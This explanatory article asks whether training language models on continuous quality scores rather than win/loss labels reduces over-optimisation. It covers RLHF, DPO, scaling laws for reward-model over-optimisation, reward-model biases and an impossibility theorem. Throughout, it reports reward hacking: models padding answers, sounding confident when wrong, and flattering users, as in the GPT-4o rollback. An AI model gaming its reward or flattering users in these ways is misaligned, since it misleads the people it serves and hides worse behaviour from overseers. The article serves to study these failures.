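# Does over-optimisation give a reason to train language models on continuous quality scores instead of win/loss labels?

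## How are language models trained on preferences, and where can the signal be coarse or fine?

Preference training adjusts a language model using judgments about which of its answers are better. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to continue text, and instruction tuning, in which it learns to reply to requests by imitating sample replies. Developers use it because nobody can write a formula for a good explanation or a tactful letter, but most people can pick the better of two. The best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), reached the public with ChatGPT in late 2022.

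Training on preferences has a persistent fault called over-optimisation. Training raises the measured quality of the answers, but past some point the measured quality can keep rising while the answers get worse. One proposed remedy is to replace the record that one answer beat another with a score for how good each answer is. Training could use such scores at any of the several steps between a judgment and a change in the model.

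### From one comparison to a reward

For example, a language model might generate two answers to the prompt "Why does bread go stale?" Answer A explains in two sentences that the starch in the crumb slowly recrystallises. Answer B is three times as long, has a friendly tone, and attributes staling entirely to drying out, which is only part of the cause. A judge, who may be a person or another language model, reads both and picks A. The dataset then records the prompt, the winner and the loser. This win/loss label shows which answer the judge preferred, but not by how much.

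Reinforcement learning needs more than a pile of such records. It needs a number for any answer the model might write, including answers that nobody has ever compared. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about how comparisons come out. Each answer has a hidden reward $r$, and the chance that A beats B is the logistic function of the difference:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

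If the two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If A's reward is higher by 1, A has a 73% chance, and if it is higher by 3, A has a 95% chance. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the difference between rewards (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

Developers then fit a reward model, usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and an answer. For a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$, fitting minimises

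$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

Suppose the reward model initially scores A at 0.2 and B, the long answer, at 1.2. The formula then gives A a 27% chance of winning. Since A won, the loss is 1.31. Fitting raises A's score and lowers B's. The loss is 0.31 when A leads by 1 and 0.05 when A leads by 3.

After training on many thousands of pairs, the reward model can give any answer a real number, although every label it learned from was a win or a loss. The sizes of these numbers come from the pattern of wins across the dataset. If answers of one kind beat answers of another kind 73 times in 100, the best-fitting gap between their rewards is 1. A reward gap therefore measures how reliably one kind of answer wins, which may differ from how much better it is.

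In the last step the language model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The standard objective for the trained model $\pi$ has two terms:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, which is the model before preference training. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the trained model's distribution over answers has moved from the reference model's. It is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over answers that the trained model $\pi$ writes. It is zero if nothing has changed. If the trained model always gives one answer that the reference model gave one time in eight, it is $\log 8$, about 2.1. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalises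 this movement. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on the sort of answer it was trained on, and because without it the trained model can end up giving only a few high-reward answers.

This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

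where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. In words, the best trained model is the reference model with each answer reweighted by its reward. Say the reference model writes B twice as often as A, and A's reward is higher by 1. With $\beta = 0.5$ the optimum multiplies the odds of A against B by $e^2$, so that A becomes 3.7 times as likely as B. With $\beta = 0.1$ the factor is $e^{10}$, and A becomes about 11,000 times as likely. The size of the reward gap therefore matters a great deal at this step, and not only its sign.

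### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues saw that one can run this solution backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it is a sum over every possible answer. But it depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so it cancels. Write $\hat r(x,y)$ for the part that remains, $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, where the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, stands in place of $\pi^*$ and both probabilities are those of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Putting $\hat r$ into the reward-model loss yields the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO):

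$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big).$$

This method trains the language model directly on the stored pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The implicit reward, $\hat r$, takes the place of the reward. It is calculated from how much more likely an answer is under the trained model than under the reference model. With $\beta = 0.1$, answer A gets an implicit reward of 0.30 if it becomes twenty times as likely as under the reference model, and answer B gets −0.16 if it becomes a fifth as likely. The gap of 0.46 corresponds to a 61% chance that A wins.

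Each training step raises the likelihood of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with a large weight when the loser has the higher implicit reward. The weight shrinks as the winner's implicit reward rises above the loser's, but it never reaches zero. This is a problem when every label on a pair favours the same response, because training keeps widening the gap between the two rewards.

DPO and RLHF have the same objective in theory, but basic DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, while RLHF uses a reward model to score answers the language model generates during training. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Amazon researchers trained an open model, gives this difference as the reason for choosing reinforcement learning over DPO.

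### Proxy, reward hacking and over-optimisation

RLHF and DPO both optimise a proxy for true quality, which is how good an answer really is by the standard developers care about. The proxy is a measured quantity, such as the reward model's score in RLHF or the implicit reward in DPO. True quality is hard to observe even in the laboratory, so experimenters usually represent it by something the model does not train against. Lambert describes an early experiment at Anthropic in which the researchers split a preference dataset in half, fitted a reward model to each half, trained a language model against one reward model and tracked its score on the other.

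Reward hacking means raising the proxy by exploiting its errors instead of by improving the answer. Over-optimisation is the stage of training at which the proxy still rises while true quality falls. One can occur without the other, but writers often treat the two as the same. For example, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists "reward overoptimization" among the synonyms and near relations of reward hacking.

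Suppose a reward model favours long answers because careful answers in its data tended to be long. Before training on this reward, a language model gives an answer about stale bread that gets a reward of 1.0 and deserves five points out of ten. Halfway through training, the answer has gained a needed explanation of the starch, but also a paragraph of padding. It now gets a reward of 2.5 and deserves seven points. Part of that reward comes from the padding, so reward hacking has begun, but the answer is better overall and is not yet over-optimised. By the end of training, the padding has replaced the explanation and added two false claims. The reward has risen to 3.5 while the points the answer deserves have fallen from seven to four, and this fall is over-optimisation.

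Over-optimisation differs from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones by the same measure. In over-optimisation, Lambert notes, the model improves on the proxy, even on new prompts, but the proxy is a flawed measure of quality. This use of the term comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023), which charted how the proxy score diverges from the quality it is meant to measure.

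*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) introduced the precise definition of reward hacking. It calls a proxy and a true reward "hackable" if, for some two ways of behaving, one scores higher on the proxy and the other scores higher on the true reward. The definition does not depend on whether training would ever move from one to the other. It is also very strict, because if every randomised way of behaving counts, a pair is unhackable only when one of the two rewards is constant.

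In one of their examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner. A cruder reward of 1 per room produces some ties, but it never ranks a worse fixed cleaning plan above a better one. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the crude reward ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning only the kitchen, by 2 to 1, while the owner prefers the kitchen, by 3 to 2.5. Whether a coarse signal misleads therefore depends on the sizes of the differences it leaves out.

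Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, later proposed a test for hacking that is closer to practice. They consider only proxies that correlate with true reward under the behaviour of some reference policy, and define hacking as optimisation that leaves true reward lower than that policy achieved. The stale-bread answer would count because it fell from seven to four, below its starting score of five. If it had stopped falling at six, it would have been over-optimised but would not have met their definition of hacking.

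### Four places for a finer signal

Judgments can be more detailed than a win/loss label. A graded label has several ordered levels and can apply to a comparison ("slightly better", "much better") or to a single answer (three out of five). A quality score measures how good one answer is on a continuous scale, and the score gap is the difference between the quality scores of two answers to the same prompt. Developers can use coarser or finer judgments at four points between the judge and the finished model.

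| Place | Coarse signal | Finer signal |
|---|---|---|
| The judgment collected | A beats B | "A is much better", or a rating for each answer |
| The reward model's training target | which answer won | how strong the preference was, or the rating itself |
| The target in direct preference training | which answer won | the score gap between the two answers |
| The reward in reinforcement learning | pass or fail | partial credit, or a reward model's score |

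Preference data often loses detail between collection and training. Annotators commonly mark comparisons on a scale of five or eight steps. Lambert reports that the developers in the early work with the eight-step scale, like others, reduced the marks to a binary signal before fitting the reward model. UltraFeedback, a popular open dataset, has a rating for each answer, and its makers formed pairs by matching the top-rated answer with a randomly chosen lower one. DPO then treats a pair rated five and four the same as a pair rated five and one.

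A training pipeline can reduce continuous scores to win/loss labels. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes scoring sampled answers with an in-house reward model and then assembling them into preference pairs for the writing part of its DPO data. Plain DPO doesn't use the scores once the pairs are formed. Using them requires changing the loss, for instance so that the gap in implicit reward between the two answers has to match the gap in their scores.

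Win/loss labels can also lead to a continuous signal. In ordinary RLHF, a reward model trained on win/loss labels alone produces continuous rewards for reinforcement learning. A team that collects careful numerical scores but then runs DPO on pairs is training on a binary signal. The choice between binary and continuous signals is therefore a different question at each of the four places, and a result at one does not carry over to the others.

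The training algorithm can make the signal coarser still. A common family of methods samples a group of answers to each prompt and rewards each one by how far its score is above the group's average. Many versions then divide by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the size of the difference. Chang and colleagues give an example with sixteen answers, of which one succeeds. That answer gets a weight of 3.75 whether it beat the others by a full point or by a tenth of a point of partial credit. They dropped the division when training their model to search the web, where a language model graded the answers with some noise. In a paired trial, the run without the division did better on held-out questions at every matched checkpoint. The result is about how well the model learned to search, and does not show which version is easier to game.

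### Where preferences still matter in 2026

Much of the reinforcement learning on language models no longer uses preferences. Programs check mathematical answers and run code against tests, and language models grade answers against written lists of criteria. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) calls training on such rewards a standard stage. Preferences are still used where no such check exists, especially for tone, style, creative writing, helpfulness on open-ended requests and the handling of unsafe requests.

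The Amazon recipe has eight stages. Those with rewards that are hard to game, such as mathematics and coding, come early, and RLHF comes last so that a gameable reward has less time to do damage. Chang and colleagues describe reward-model scores as unbounded and noisy, and warn that a higher score does not always mean a better response. They collected no new human labels. Instead, they scored the answers with an existing open reward model and took only the prompts from an older human-preference dataset. The RLHF stage raised the model's win rate on a benchmark of difficult open-ended prompts from 83% to 89%, and on its creative-writing part from 39% to 53%. Another language model judged those wins, so the gain shows agreement between two models and is weaker evidence of what human readers would prefer.

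DPO is also still used. *Index SLM Technical Report* describes using it to target writing, instruction following and safety, with more than 100,000 pairs and $\beta = 0.1$.

During reinforcement learning, NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses a generative reward model, a language model that reasons in writing before it gives a verdict. It compares every pair of answers that the model being trained has just written to a prompt, and the training code combines the results into one reward per answer. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), whose recipe it follows, argues that generative reward models are preferable to Bradley–Terry reward models because they generalise better and so lower the risk of reward hacking.

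## How does gaming develop during preference training, and how large is it?

A reward model scores most answers about right and some much too high. Training makes all high-scoring answers more likely, including the overrated ones. Whether quality rises or falls depends on how the reward model's errors change as the language model moves away from its starting point.

### Why selecting for reward also selects for errors

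In the simplest case, an answer's reward is its true quality plus an error that has nothing to do with quality. Suppose both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. An answer whose reward is 2 above average is then only 1 better than average, and the rest is luck. In general,

$$\text{expected quality gain} = \text{reward gain}\times\frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality}+\text{variance of error}}.$$

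Picking the highest-reward answer out of ten raises reward by about 2.2 on average and quality by 1.1. Picking from a thousand raises them by 4.6 and 2.3. Picking from more answers widens the gap between reward and quality, but quality keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who derive the formula behind these figures in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, conclude that errors of this kind cannot by themselves make answers worse.

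Quality falls only if the reward model's errors grow as training proceeds. For example, a reward model trained on answers of 50 to 300 words may learn to score longer answers higher, which can work well in that range. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards answers of 900 words, where extra length no longer helps but the reward model still gives it higher scores, because its training data had no answers that long. Gao and colleagues expect this second kind of error to cause most of the fall, though their experiments do not isolate it.

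How far a flaw spreads also depends on how common it was at the start. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that the optimum of the standard objective makes a trait more common exactly when the reference model's answers with the trait have a higher average $\exp(r/\beta)$ than its answers without it. For example, suppose the reference model agrees with a user's mistake in 30% of its answers, and agreeing always earns 1 more unit of reward than correcting the mistake. With $\beta = 0.5$, the optimum multiplies the odds of agreeing by 7.4, which raises the share from 30% to 76%. A starting share of 1% would rise only to 7%. With $\beta = 0.1$, a starting share of 1% would rise to more than 99%.

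Under weak optimisation, a trait becomes more common if answers with it get higher rewards on average. Under strong optimisation, a few answers with extremely high rewards can outweigh all the others, because an answer's weight grows exponentially with its reward. A trait can then become more common even if it usually lowers the reward. Checking a reward model on typical answers is therefore a poor way to predict what heavy training against it will produce.

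*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) traces a failed training run to a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Because these answers earned inflated rewards, the language model kept producing apologies until the run collapsed.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure over-optimisation from start to finish, which would have taken far more human judgments than they could afford. Instead of people, they used a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, and treated its score as true quality. For 100,000 pairs of answers, they recorded only which answer had the higher gold score. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these win/loss labels and kept the rest for validation. Then they optimised language models from the GPT-3 series against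 each proxy and tracked the gold score.

They optimised against the proxy using reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ sampling. Best-of-$n$ sampling leaves the language model unchanged. The model writes $n$ answers to a prompt, and the one with the highest proxy reward is kept. A larger $n$ means stronger optimisation, and the KL divergence from the original model is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which reaches about 10 at $n = 60{,}000$. Under both methods, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

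One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With $n = 10$, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which it scored at 0.23 and the gold model scored at 0.48. With $n = 100$, it picked an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With $n = 30{,}000$, it picked a definition of a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. The gold model has errors of its own, so the experiment measures only the damage from the mismatch between proxy and gold. Gao and colleagues say the main thing their set-up leaves out is the further mismatch between labels and what people really want.

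Averaged over many prompts, the gold score followed simple curves. Write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence and $R(d)$ for the gain in gold score over the starting model. Then

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty coefficient in the training objective. Roughly, $\alpha$ is the initial gain in quality per unit of distance from the starting model, and $\beta$ is how quickly that gain shrinks. The best-of-$n$ formula, chosen using results up to $n = 1{,}000$, then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The reinforcement-learning formula fails very close to the starting model, where it implies an infinitely steep gain.

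The reinforcement-learning curve peaks where its derivative is zero, at $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. For $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$, the curve runs as follows.

| Distance $d$ | KL divergence | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | 27 | 2.6 |
| 10.3 | 106 | 3.1 (peak) |
| 20.6 | 425 | 1.9 |
| 28.0 | 786 | 0 |

These constants are illustrative and do not come from any experiment, but the following proportions hold for any positive constants. Stopping at half the peak distance (a quarter of the KL divergence) keeps 85% of the best possible gain. Going to twice the peak distance loses 39% of it, and at about 2.7 times the peak distance the whole gain is gone. Stopping too early therefore loses less of the gain than stopping too late by the same factor.

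Larger reward models gave a higher peak. In reinforcement learning, one value of $\alpha$ fitted all sizes, and $\beta$ fell smoothly as the reward model grew. Small changes in $\beta$ matter a lot. In the example above, lowering it from 0.3 to 0.25 moves the peak from 10.3 to 20.1 and raises the best gain from 3.1 to 5.0.

More data helped too. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons predicted the gold model's choices barely better than chance. Training on four times as many different comparisons brought a substantial improvement, which going over the same comparisons four times did not.

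Model size and a KL penalty mattered less than one might expect. A language model of 6 billion parameters started from better answers than one of 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL distance. A KL penalty worked like stopping early and gave no better quality at a given distance, though this result may depend on the experiment's settings. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for a similar change in scores, so a distance that is safe for one method can't be assumed safe for another.

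*Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives a newer estimate of the loss. The researchers rewarded models with a score against a written list of criteria, then tested them on questions unlike those in training. On medical questions, gold quality peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, about a tenth below its peak, while the proxy climbed to 72%. On science questions, gold quality peaked at 67.5% and averaged 50.4% over the same late steps, about a quarter below its peak.

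### The same curve without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that DPO is also prone to over-optimisation, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply other loss functions to the same gap in implicit reward. For each method they tried seven strengths of the constraint that keeps the model near the reference model. As a proxy for true quality, they used how often GPT-4 preferred the models' summaries to those in the dataset.

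With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the constraint loosened. The decline often began early in training. Loosely constrained models did best about a quarter of the way through their first pass over the data and then got worse, so repeated exposure to the same pairs can't explain the decline. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately, while the largest held up better and hardly declined at all with IPO.

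The formula $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$ fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the shared hump is better established than the exact formula.

DPO never uses a reward model to score new answers, so the cause cannot be quite the same as in RLHF. Rafailov and colleagues point to how weakly the loss constrains the model. The loss depends only on the gap in implicit reward between the two answers in a pair, so both answers can become less likely while the gap stays the same. The lost probability has to go to answers outside the dataset.

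Their smallest example has one prompt and three possible answers. In the data, the first answer beats the second once and loses to it once. The loss is lowest whenever these two answers have equal implicit rewards. A model can achieve this by giving each a probability of one half, but putting all its probability on the third answer, which no judge has seen, gives the same loss. In a slightly larger simulation, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

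The decline was hard to see in ordinary training statistics. Among models of the same size, the implicit reward's accuracy in picking the winner of a pair was not clearly related to the quality of the summaries. A team that watches only loss and accuracy could train well past peak quality without noticing.

Models trained with DPO tend to write longer and longer answers, so the researchers tested whether length explained the hump by adding a length correction to the DPO loss. The correction changed the relation between distance and win rate, but the hump remained and may have got worse. Under tight constraints, the corrected model did worse than the ordinary one, so length is only one of the features being gamed.

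### How far a given amount of data lets training go

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of dataset size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence that the developers allow, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}.$$

In a simple model, the qualities of the possible answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $m$ draws lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the average, which grows very slowly with $m$. A dataset of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ different answers and carries no information about any others, so even perfect use of the data can do no better than find the best of those $2M$ answers. Separately, a model within a KL divergence of $K$ cannot gain more than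 $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, and the smaller of the two limits applies.

If every answer in the data is a candidate for the given prompt, the ceiling is 3.8 standard deviations with 600 comparisons and 5.2 with 300,000. Increasing the data 500-fold therefore raises the ceiling by 37%.

The allowed KL divergence should grow in step with $\log M$, where $M$ is the amount of labelled data. Doubling the data justifies only about 0.7 more, and ten times the data about 2.3 more. A smaller allowance leaves information in the labels unused, while a larger one adds risk with little likely gain. The safe distance therefore depends on the labels used to train the reward model, whereas earlier work took the reward model as given and studied how far to optimise against it.

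Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 win/loss comparisons. For the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 99.0% for a curve in $\log M$, 80% for one in $\sqrt M$ and 57% for a straight line in $M$. This is strong evidence that returns to data diminish sharply, but the results for this proxy barely distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$. The difference between those two fits was clearer for the larger proxies.

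They also repeated the test with noisy labels, drawing each winner at random according to the Bradley–Terry model. This changed a third of the labels, but the slow growth remained. All the optimisation used best-of-$n$ or a reweighting of answers the reference model had already written. Reinforcement learning uses KL divergence much less efficiently, so the figures of 0.7 and 2.3 do not apply to it directly.

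### What gamed answers look like

Reward models mostly overrate features that are easy to produce and see. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists length, paragraph breaks, bold text and exclamation marks (such as opening an answer with "Sure!").

*BiasReducer* (2026) tests whether reward models can score the shorter answer higher when people prefer it. It uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare two models' answers, and selects pairs in which the voter rejected an answer that was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting.

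The bias towards length has reversed in some recent reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four recent models and one older one on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a short correct answer, a padded correct answer and a wrong answer. A model with no length bias would rank the correct answer above the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer was short or padded. The older model ranked the correct answer higher more often when it was padded. Several of the newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the bias towards length, did so less often when it was padded, and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

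All five models also gave lower scores to answers that expressed doubt. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of correct answers reduced the models' accuracy in picking them by 22.6% on average. The models gave wrong answers higher rewards when they sounded certain. Training a language model against any of the five would therefore reward a confident tone whether or not the answer was correct.

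Suppressing one of these features can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning with a penalty on every extra token. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident. Its accuracy dropped on open factual questions and held steady on multiple-choice ones. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed near their starting levels, so the penalty caused the changes. This is consistent with the failure of the length correction in DPO.

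A bias towards flattery is harder to remove than a bias towards length, because agreeing with a user is often right. Fein and colleagues took questions on which each reward model ranked the correct answer first, then added a message in which the user suggested a wrong one. The reward models then ranked the user's wrong answer first in 24% to 63% of cases. The rate was 58% for one of the recent models, so newer models are not reliably safe from this. Removing the part of the internal signal that tracked agreement was not a solution, because it also made the models less likely to favour agreement with users who were right.

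Shapira and colleagues tested how selection affects such a bias. For each prompt containing a user's mistake, they collected 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers received higher reward on average, and best-of-$n$ sampling made agreeing answers more common as $n$ grew. On the other prompts, which were the majority, the reward model favoured corrections, and sampling made agreeing answers less common. Optimisation thus strengthens whichever tendency the reward model already has on a given prompt.

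### Flattery in ChatGPT and selection on Chatbot Arena

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. It withdrew the update, starting on 28 April, because the new version flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

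The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also says that user ratings can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift towards flattery. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback.

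Before OpenAI approved the update, its offline tests showed no serious problem, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but OpenAI had no test for flattery at that stage and went ahead because the users had responded well. This is what gaming would look like from inside a company, with a measured signal improving while the behaviour gets worse. OpenAI's account does not show how much the thumbs data contributed, because the update also changed other things, including the use of memory and fresher data, and OpenAI published no run without the new reward.

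Developers can also optimise for public rankings. On Chatbot Arena, visitors enter a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The site turns the votes into scores with a version of the Bradley–Terry model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

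A company that publishes only the best of many scores is doing best-of-$n$ selection, which rewards luck. To show this, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, a difference well within the margin of error, but four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

Singh and colleagues also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on varying amounts of Arena data. Raising the share of Arena data from 0% to 70% lifted the win rate on a benchmark of Arena prompts from 23.5% to 49.9%, as judged by GPT-4o. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. The model had learned to do well on Arena prompts without improving more broadly. This falls short of over-optimisation, because its answers to those prompts may really have been better, and it was trained to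 imitate sample answers rather than to maximise a reward.

### Which results used win/loss labels

The curves of Gao and colleagues, the DPO results of Rafailov and colleagues and the scaling law of Aouad and colleagues are all based on win/loss labels. Chatbot Arena also scores models from pairwise votes. The thumbs data in the GPT-4o episode was binary too, but users rated each answer on its own instead of comparing two. *Rubric Dropout* scored answers against written criteria and found the same rise and fall, so over-optimisation does not require win/loss labels.

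The theory of Aouad and colleagues also limits how much finer labels could help, at least in their simplified setting. Their ceiling rests on the fact that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, so it would be the same if a judge had given each of those answers an exact score. When the data and the allowed KL divergence are large, well-chosen win/loss comparisons come within a factor of $\sqrt 2$ of that ceiling, so exact scores could raise the best achievable gain by at most 41%. But the setting treats the quality of each answer as independent of the others, whereas real reward models generalise from one answer to similar ones. The argument does not cover how finer labels would affect that generalisation, or how steeply quality falls after the peak.

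No study here trained otherwise identical models on win/loss labels and on scores, so none alone shows that the label format causes over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues could have made this comparison, because their gold model gave every answer a numerical score, but they recorded only which answer in each pair won. They also tried drawing the winner at random in proportion to the gold model's confidence, found the results noisier, and went back to fixed labels.

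## What does a win/loss label leave out, and does the omission favour superficial improvements?

Suppose one new answer corrects a dangerous dose in a reply about medicine, and another corrects a spelling mistake in a reply about holidays. A judge prefers each new answer to the old one, so the dataset records one win for each. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that no algorithm can learn from these labels which correction matters more, because the labels don't contain that information.

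Their argument has four steps:

1. Developers want the model that is best overall, across all the prompts it will meet.
2. Training cannot give every prompt its best possible answer. The model has limited capacity and the KL penalty limits how far it can move, so some improvements come at the expense of others.
3. To choose well between improvements, training needs to know how large each one is.
4. A win/loss label records which answer is better and nothing about the size of the difference.

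In their example, model A avoids a medical error on one prompt, which is worth 100 points. Model B has slightly better style on the other two prompts, worth 0.2 points each. B wins on two of the three prompts, but A is better by 99.6 points in total.

The argument depends heavily on step 2. If training could change the answer to each prompt without affecting any other, it would only need to pick the winner every time, and how much better the winner was would never matter. To look for trade-offs, Whitfill and Slocum tracked the DPO loss on 100 held-out pairs during a training run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the pairs ended with a higher loss than they started with. Trade-offs between prompts would produce this pattern, but so would wrong labels or poor generalisation.

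### The impossibility theorem

Write $\pi \succsim \pi'$ if the developer finds model $\pi$ at least as good as model $\pi'$. This relation compares whole models, but it also implies a preference between answers to any one prompt. Answer $y$ is at least as good as $y'$ for prompt $x$, written $y \succsim_x y'$, if replacing $y'$ with $y$ never makes a model worse. Under four standard axioms of decision theory, the developer ranks models by adding up the quality $r$ of their answers:

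$$U(\pi) = \sum_{x}\sum_{y} \pi(y\mid x)\, r(x,y).$$

Multiplying every $r$ by the same positive number leaves this ranking of models unchanged, but multiplying $r$ by ten on just one prompt can change which model is best, even though the answers to that prompt stay in the same order.

A win/loss dataset has the form

$$D_{\succsim} = \big\{(x_i,\, y_i,\, y_i',\, \mathbf{1}[\,y_i \succsim_{x_i} y_i'\,])\big\},$$

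where the last entry is 1 if the first answer is at least as good as the second and 0 otherwise. Let $\mathcal F$ be the set of models that training could reach, and let $f$ be any algorithm that picks one of them using the data. The theorem states that no $f$ satisfies

$$f(D_{\succsim}, \mathcal F) \succsim \pi \quad\text{for all } \pi \in \mathcal F$$

for every feasible set $\mathcal F$ and every preference relation $\succsim$. In words, no algorithm that uses only wins and losses always finds the best model within reach.

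Two models and two prompts are enough for the proof. Model 1 gives the better answer to a medical prompt, and model 2 gives the better answer to a prompt where only spelling matters. The example also has two developers, who value these improvements differently.

| | Value of model 1's advantage on the medical prompt | Value of model 2's advantage on the spelling prompt | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
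| First developer | 10 | 1 | Model 1 |
| Second developer | 1 | 10 | Model 2 |

The two developers agree about which answer is better on each prompt, so they produce identical labels, however many pairs they judge. The algorithm therefore gives both developers the same model, and one of them gets the worse model.

### Does the omission favour superficial improvements?

The two developers' positions in the proof are symmetrical, so an algorithm could just as well err by neglecting spelling. For win/loss labels to favour superficial improvements, such improvements must also be more common in the data or easier to make. This is plausible, because a model can usually change its tone more easily than it can correct a fact it doesn't know, but it is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

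Training on win/loss labels can promote a trivial improvement as strongly as an important one. Suppose the reference model gives the better answer half the time on both a medical and a spelling prompt. The better medical answer is worth 10 points more than the worse one, and the better spelling answer is worth 0.1 points more. Suppose also that judges pick the better answer equally reliably in both cases, so a reward model trained on wins gives both the same reward gap, say 2. With $\beta = 1$, the optimum of the standard objective raises the share of better answers from 50% to 88% on both prompts.

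If the reward instead equals the true points, and $\beta$ is set so that the total KL divergence stays the same, the share of better answers becomes 99% on the medical prompt and 51% on the spelling prompt. The expected gain over the two prompts is 4.9 points, compared with 3.8 for win/loss training. In this example, win/loss training uses the allowed KL divergence less efficiently, but it still improves the answers to both prompts.

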